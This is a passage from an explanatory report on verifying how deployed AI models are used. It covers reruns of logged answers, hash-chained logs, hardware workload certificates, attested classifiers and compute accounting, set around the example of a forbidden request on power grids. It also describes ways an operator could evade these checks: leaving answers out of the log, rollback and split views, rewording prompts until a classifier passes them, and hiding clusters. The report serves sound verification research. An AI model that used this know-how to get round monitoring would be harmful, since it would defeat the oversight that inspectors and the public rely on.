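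The rerun can still help whoever reviews the request. If the employee replaced the logged prompt with a question about gardening but left the answer alone, the rerun would expose the edit. If the rerun matches the log, the reviewer can be more confident that the prompt and answer belong together, and can judge the request on its content.

### An answer missing from the log

If the server answers the 9:20 request without logging it, the verifier has nothing to rerun. Raising $p$ to 100 percent doesn't help, because $p$ is a share of the logged answers. An attacker could also log a harmless prompt with its genuine answer and send the dangerous answer over the network. The logged pair would pass. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge this by making correct logging an assumption.

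The verifier therefore needs a complete record of outputs from a source the attacker doesn't control. Cankaya and colleagues propose devices on the data center's outside connections that hash all traffic, so the operator has to account for every message.

Even without that record, a bit-exact rerun may give a small clue that a server processed a secret request. If the server ran it in the same batch as four declared requests, the larger batch can change the rounding in the declared answers. But Cankaya found that neighboring batch sizes sometimes give identical results. A secret request in its own batch would leave no trace in the other answers. A rerun can also miss hidden training that runs beside genuine requests. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) looks for such training in the electric current the chips draw. It cites an earlier study in which a program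 used the current to distinguish training from other work with 97 percent accuracy on unfamiliar types of model.

| Event | Result of the rerun | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted model | Mismatches, usually clear over many tokens | A trusted copy of the declared model |
| Secretly fine-tuned model | Mismatches that may be too small to see | Bit-exact reruns, and approval of each adapter |
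| Forbidden request, answered faithfully | Match | A review of the prompt and the user's permissions |
| Answer missing from the log | No rerun | A complete record of outputs |

### Who runs the check, and at what cost

The simplest verifier is a separate team at the developer, which already has the weights. That team could catch an intruder or a lone insider, but an executive who approved the substitution could also tell the team to ignore it. An outside auditor would be more independent, but giving the auditor a copy of the weights would create another place to steal them from. With a hardware lock, the key service could instead release the weights to a verification server whose software both sides have approved, and that server could send out only its verdict.

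Rerunning an answer takes less computing than producing it did, so auditing 1 percent of answers adds less than 1 percent to the total computing. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that 3,200 audits of 6,000 tokens each take about $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, roughly the same as the small fine-tuning job in the section on AFTUNE. Three ordinary processors could do this in theory, or about 30 after allowing for the work of imitating a graphics chip's rounding. Storing the logs and investigating the alarms would probably cost more than the reruns.

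Customers can't rerun a closed model, but they might check a mathematical proof of its work. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks the provider to prove some of the answers. The method slows the service by about 1 percent. It assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10 percent of requests, and it excludes cheating that requires extra computing. Those assumptions suit a company that is cutting corners but not an insider who wants 40 forbidden answers.

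*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) offers proofs that also hide the system prompt and the model's written reasoning. One proof took 450 seconds on a graphics chip for a model with 0.6 billion weights. With the default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Stricter settings make the proofs slower. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by having the provider commit to a record of the whole calculation and then reveal only a few randomly chosen parts.

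### Access to private prompts

Rerunning a request requires the exact prompt, the system prompt and any earlier conversation. If a service deletes each request after answering it, as Apple's does, its outputs can't be checked this way. The operator could keep all requests encrypted for an hour, publish hashes of them, and only then pick a random 1 percent to rerun and delete the rest.

Any machine that reruns a request has to process its text, as *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) notes for servers that take on part of another machine's work. But no person has to read it. A verification server in a trusted execution environment could decrypt a hospital's prompt, compare the answer, report "match" and erase everything. The forbidden request at 9:20 would get the same report. To catch it, a filter inside the environment would also have to screen the prompt,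 and someone would eventually have to read what the filter flagged.

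## Usage records for international agreements

The checks described so far work best when the operator wants to catch whoever is misusing its model. Under an international agreement, the operator may be the one breaking the rules, perhaps on its government's orders. It runs the machines, keeps the logs and can tell its staff what to say, so outside inspectors need records they can trust even though the operator produced them.

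*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers a state that could enlist its chip designers, manufacturers and cloud providers to hide a violation. Inspectors would have to establish that the operator did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the declared data centers did nothing else, and that no hidden data centers existed. An attestation made at startup can't prove any of this, so the inspectors need usage attestation, which is hardware-backed evidence about the work the model did after startup.

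Suppose two countries agree not to use their most capable models to plan attacks on power grids. One of them declares a cluster that serves a locked model to its ministries. An official asks the model how to shut down the other country's grid, and the operator is willing to help.

### What a workload certificate covers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes hardware-backed workload certificates, which are signed records of how a chip produced a result. They depend on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved firmware and an approved operating system. This software would monitor the chip's work and sign the certificates with a private key that the operator can't read.

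When loading a job, the operator declares whether it is training or inference and which parts of memory will hold the weights, the training data and the users' prompts. The system software checks this declaration against the code and the data moving through the chip. In training, for example, chips regularly pool their results to update the weights, so a job declared as inference shouldn't show that pattern. Watching only what enters and leaves the cluster wouldn't be enough, because the operator could disguise newly trained weights as ordinary output.

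The inspectors don't need to see the prompts or the weights. The system software could run the agreed tests and send the inspectors a signed result. Or it could sign a record of the data, which the inspectors would test later inside a trusted execution environment or on a separate cluster that both sides guard. For the ministries' cluster, a certificate might state that the declared model produced a certain answer from a certain prompt, with hashes in place of the text.

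A dishonest operator could add chips that lack this software to the cluster and run the secret work on them. The certified chips would therefore have to check that the chips they connect to run the same software. No one has yet solved the harder problem of recognizing weights and data that the operator has disguised.

### Receipts from a second processor

A separate "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip would produce the receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose, and would handle everything going in or out of the chip. The processor could be simple and open-source, so rival countries could both examine its design. AI chips are much more complicated, and their designs are mostly secret.

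Each receipt describes what data a chip processed and how. The guarantee processors can combine receipts into a broader claim that reveals less. For example, they could combine receipts for the work of three chips into one showing that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations, without giving the actual number.

The guarantee processors must avoid counting the same work twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a chip that does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, the second would report 3,000, and the first would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed. When it receives another processor's list, it keeps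 the higher count for each chip. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

A full record of the chips' instructions would be far larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce 10 kilobytes a second, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, or about 86 terabytes a day. The short list wouldn't help with the official's question, because a single answer is too small to notice in the total.

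For misuse of a running model, producing receipts for individual inference jobs is probably a better use of the hardware than counting operations. According to Petrie and colleagues, these receipts could show that the operator had particular safeguards running when the model answered. Petrie and Aarne also suggest keeping detailed logs on site, like an aircraft's black box, and opening them only after an incident.

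### A short hash chain

The operator may hold the records for months, so the inspectors need to know that it hasn't edited them. A hash chain makes edits visible by combining each new entry with the hash before it. If $e_i$ is an entry and $H_i$ is the hash after it, then

$$H_i = h(H_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Suppose a server logs how many requests it answers each hour, and the first three entries are 12, 40 and 7. As a toy hash, multiply the previous hash by 31, add the new entry, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Starting from zero, the first hash is 12, and the next two are

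$$31 \times 12 + 40 = 412 \to 24 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 31 \times 24 + 7 = 751 \to 72$$

The operator sends the inspectors the number 72 at the end of the third hour. If it later changes the 40 to 30, the second hash becomes 14 and the third becomes 53, which doesn't match. (With only 97 possible values, a cheat could easily find a false log that ends in 72. Real hashes have so many possible values that this is infeasible.)

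The chain doesn't protect entries made after the last hash the inspectors received. If they have no hash from the third hour, the operator can show them only the first two entries, which correctly end in 24, and claim that the server then shut down. This is called a rollback. The operator could also keep two chains and show different ones to different inspectors. This is called a split view, and inspectors can catch it by comparing their hashes.

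*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system that keeps the log in a separate trusted execution environment. Each model server is tied to one log, and users can check that the records they read come from that log. Before a user's data goes to the provider or an outside service, CORDE records the exact content, the recipient and the stated reason. The data can't leave until the log confirms the entry. On a server with an Nvidia H100, a set of tasks for AI agents took 0.44 percent longer with CORDE.

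CORDE would need changes before inspectors could use it. It is designed to protect users from the provider, so it doesn't treat an answer returned to the user as a disclosure. The official's answer would therefore leave no entry in the log. An inspectors' version could withhold each answer until the log had recorded hashes of the prompt and the answer. Shiina and colleagues also assume that the provider won't cheat if users would see an error as a result. But a state might well accept the error and blame it on a crash, since users may be unable to tell the difference.

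### Unaltered, complete and truthful

Even an unaltered log can leave out some of the work or misdescribe its purpose. Hardware is good at revealing altered entries and fairly good at revealing missing ones, but it can do little about a misdescribed purpose.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers several ways to find missing certificates. A chip could keep a count that only goes up, so if the count is 5,000 and the operator produces 4,999 certificates, one is missing. A chip that never loses power could keep the certificates in its memory. Or the chip could limit its own functions unless the inspectors regularly confirm that they have received its certificates.

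Inspectors could also compare the declared work with the cluster's capacity, which is called compute accounting. The difficulty is that chips seldom run at full speed. Suppose 10,000 chips run all day, for a total of 240,000 chip-hours. Each could perform at most $10^{15}$ operations a second, and the declared jobs needed $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed, the declared jobs account for

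$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{23}}{3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 229{,}000 \ \text{chip-hours}$$

This is 95 percent of the total. But if the chips could have run the same jobs at 50 percent, the jobs explain only 183,000 chip-hours and leave 57,000 unexplained. The inspectors can't tell from these figures whether the operator ran a secret job or just wrote slow software.

A dishonest operator could also exaggerate the declared work, for example by claiming to have run a job more often than it did. Power meters would help check the total amount of work, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the operator controls the chips' clock speeds, number formats and idle states, none of which a meter measures. A meter alone also can't confirm that the declared work ran at all.

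If a server answers questions, watching its network with the traffic-hashing devices that Cankaya and colleagues propose may be easier. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything the devices send to the inspectors, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The devices wouldn't detect secret work whose results never left the server.

| Hardware | Altered entries | Missing work | False purpose |
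|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and a signing key on the AI chip | Reveals them | Reveals missing certificates if the chip keeps a count | Only what the approved tests can recognize |
| Guarantee processor | Reveals them | Can account for all work on the chips it guards | Only what the approved tests can recognize |
| Log in a trusted execution environment | Reveals them | Covers only what the servers send it | No help |
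| Network devices | Reveal changes to logged messages | Reveal unlogged messages | No help |
| Power meters | No help | May reveal large gaps | No help |

All of these assume that the hardware itself is sound and that the operator hasn't tampered with it.

### How the 2026 reviews rate the technology

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing models in use. It classes attested inference, in which a protected environment signs evidence of which model ran, as "near-term", meaning roughly two to three years away. Hardware-backed certificates for individual outputs need research that could take five to ten years.

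Ansari was less optimistic in an April review of hardware, which found that attesting a workload on AI chips and producing claims with a guarantee processor both still need research. The review rated remote attestation as near-term for ordinary commercial use, but as still needing research if it must withstand a state with physical access to the chips. One reason for caution was that protected environments couldn't yet span several graphics chips, though the source for that dates from April 2025 and it may no longer be true.

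All these ratings are one person's judgment. For the September review, a second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed on five, and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

Ansari also compared the services that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI described in their documentation in May 2026. All four metered the use of their models and tied requests to customer accounts. Google and Amazon rented out protected environments, but customers couldn't get attested inference through either company's main service for querying models. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such option. By November, Shiina and colleagues could cite a confidential inference service from Microsoft and efforts toward one at OpenAI and Anthropic.

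None of the four companies signed a certificate that covered everything from the prompt to the answer. The closest thing was a signature that Anthropic and Google put on a model's reasoning so that their own servers can recognize the reasoning when a customer sends it back. Like ordinary cloud logs, the signature is useful to an investigator who trusts the company.

An international agreement needs evidence that doesn't depend on trusting whoever runs the service. Ansari found that 17 of the 20 methods were inadequate against a state that runs its own service, and none was fully adequate. The other three (attested inference, signed records of reasoning and tool use, and rate limits) offered partial protection. The score for rate limits seems generous, since the state can set the limits itself.

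### A classifier inside the attested software

To learn what the model is used for without reading everyone's prompts, the inspectors could put a classifier, a program that sorts requests into allowed and forbidden ones, inside the attested software. The classifier is usually another AI model. Both countries would examine it and include its hash in the measurement, so a server without it would receive no key to the locked weights. It would check each prompt and its answer inside the protected environment and send the inspectors only a signed daily count of violations. For a service with 10 million requests a day, that count would fit in 24 bits, which is too little to reveal much about anyone's prompts.

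Companies are starting to build similar systems for their own use. Shiina and colleagues describe OpenAI's Private Safety Processing as an automated safety review that releases only a limited set of predefined signals.

Inspectors could learn very little from a bare count of violations, though. Suppose the classifier catches 90 percent of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. With 10 million requests a day, an honest operator would report about 10,000 violations, all of them false alarms. An operator that also answered 100 forbidden requests would report about 10,090. Even if the false alarms were independent, their number would typically vary by about 100 from day to day, enough to hide the extra 90.

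A second review inside the protected environment would help a lot. If a stronger model checked the flagged requests, again caught 90 percent of the real violations, and wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in 1,000, about 81 real violations and ten false alarms would remain. People could read those 91 prompts in an afternoon. The two models would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the actual result would be worse.

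The operator can also look for the classifier's blind spots. Petrie and Aarne warn that someone trying to get a forbidden computing job past an automated check could keep changing the job until it passes. The same method should work with prompts. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but a state might steal it, and some agreements would require openness. Petrie and Aarne suggest improving the check over time and running it again on old records, so that anyone who cheats today risks discovery later. To allow this for prompts, the operator would have to keep encrypted copies for years.

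A classifier separate from the model has a clear advantage over safeguards trained into the model because, as Ansari notes, outside controls can survive fine-tuning that removes those safeguards.

### The 9:20 request, check by check

Suppose the operator answers the official's question on the declared cluster and hides nothing. The table shows what happens to the request at each check, including the rerun of the answer described in the previous section.

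| Check | Result for the 9:20 request |
|---|---|
| Attestation at startup | Passes, because the software is approved |
| The operator's declaration | Passes, because the job really is inference on the declared model |
| Workload certificate | Passes, with correct hashes of the model, prompt and answer |
| Hash chain | Passes, because nobody has edited the log |
| Count of certificates | Passes, because none is missing |
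| Compute account | Passes, because the work is declared |
| Network devices | Pass, because the answer that left matches the log |
| Rerun | Passes, because the declared model gives the same answer |
| Attested classifier | Flags the request if the wording gives it away |
| Review of flagged requests | Depends on what the reviewers make of it |

The operator could instead leave the request out of the log. This would be even harder to detect from the compute account than a small fine-tuning job, because a model that uses 100 billion weights needs roughly a second of one chip's time to process a prompt and answer of 2,000 tokens. But the count of certificates or the network devices could reveal the gap. It would be safer for the operator to word the request so that it sounds harmless and log it accurately.

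*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls such declarations "honest but non-compliant". If the classifier flags the request, the official might say that the ministry was testing its own country's defenses. This explanation would be hard to believe if the prompt named foreign substations, but reviewers would have no way to tell whether it was true if the prompt asked about a type of control equipment that both countries use.

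### Objections and replies

Governments and companies may refuse to expose their models and prompts to a rival's inspectors. Proponents reply that the tests can run in a protected environment and release only a verdict. Petrie and Aarne add that regulators could receive detailed logs after a delay, when the technical secrets in them are less valuable. The delay reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ansari argues that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

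Both sides also have to trust the hardware that protects the secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such security features from Intel and AMD. According to the paper, the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. This is a good reason to use simpler, separate devices that both sides can inspect.

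Cost is a more manageable objection. Replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, but adding devices to existing data centers would be much cheaper. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version of their device in a few months. Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle either. Sending an answer one token at a time adds about 200 bytes to each token, so 10 million 500-token answers a day would add up to about a terabyte.

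Recording the traffic between servers inside a cluster is much harder, since each device could fill a terabyte drive within ten seconds. The inspectors would have to settle for random samples. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1 or 2 percent normally, 5 percent to satisfy regulations, and 20 percent with strong political support.

Ambiguous purposes are harder to deal with. Petrie and colleagues concede that hardware can check a claim automatically only if someone can state it precisely. For other claims, they suggest that the inspectors' representative could read the records in a controlled room and take away only a conclusion. An AI agent might eventually do this job, with less risk of retaining details from the records.

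If the evidence is still unclear, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends a series of increasingly severe steps, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, a temporary pause of the cluster or a partial penalty. The inspectors could then respond without accusing a country of breaking the agreement, though these steps wouldn't prove what the official intended.

The most serious objection is that a state could use hardware it never declared. None of these records covers a cluster that inspectors don't know about, and Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of their design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes having inspectors track chips from the factory until their destruction, and also using whistleblowers, interviews with staff and spying.

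Hardware-locked weights would help if the state were using another country's model, because a key service outside its control would refuse to unlock the weights on the hidden chips. But a state that trained its own model could keep an unencrypted copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* aims to catch uses of thousands of chips over several months, so its methods could miss a few machines in a basement answering 40 questions about a power grid in an afternoon.
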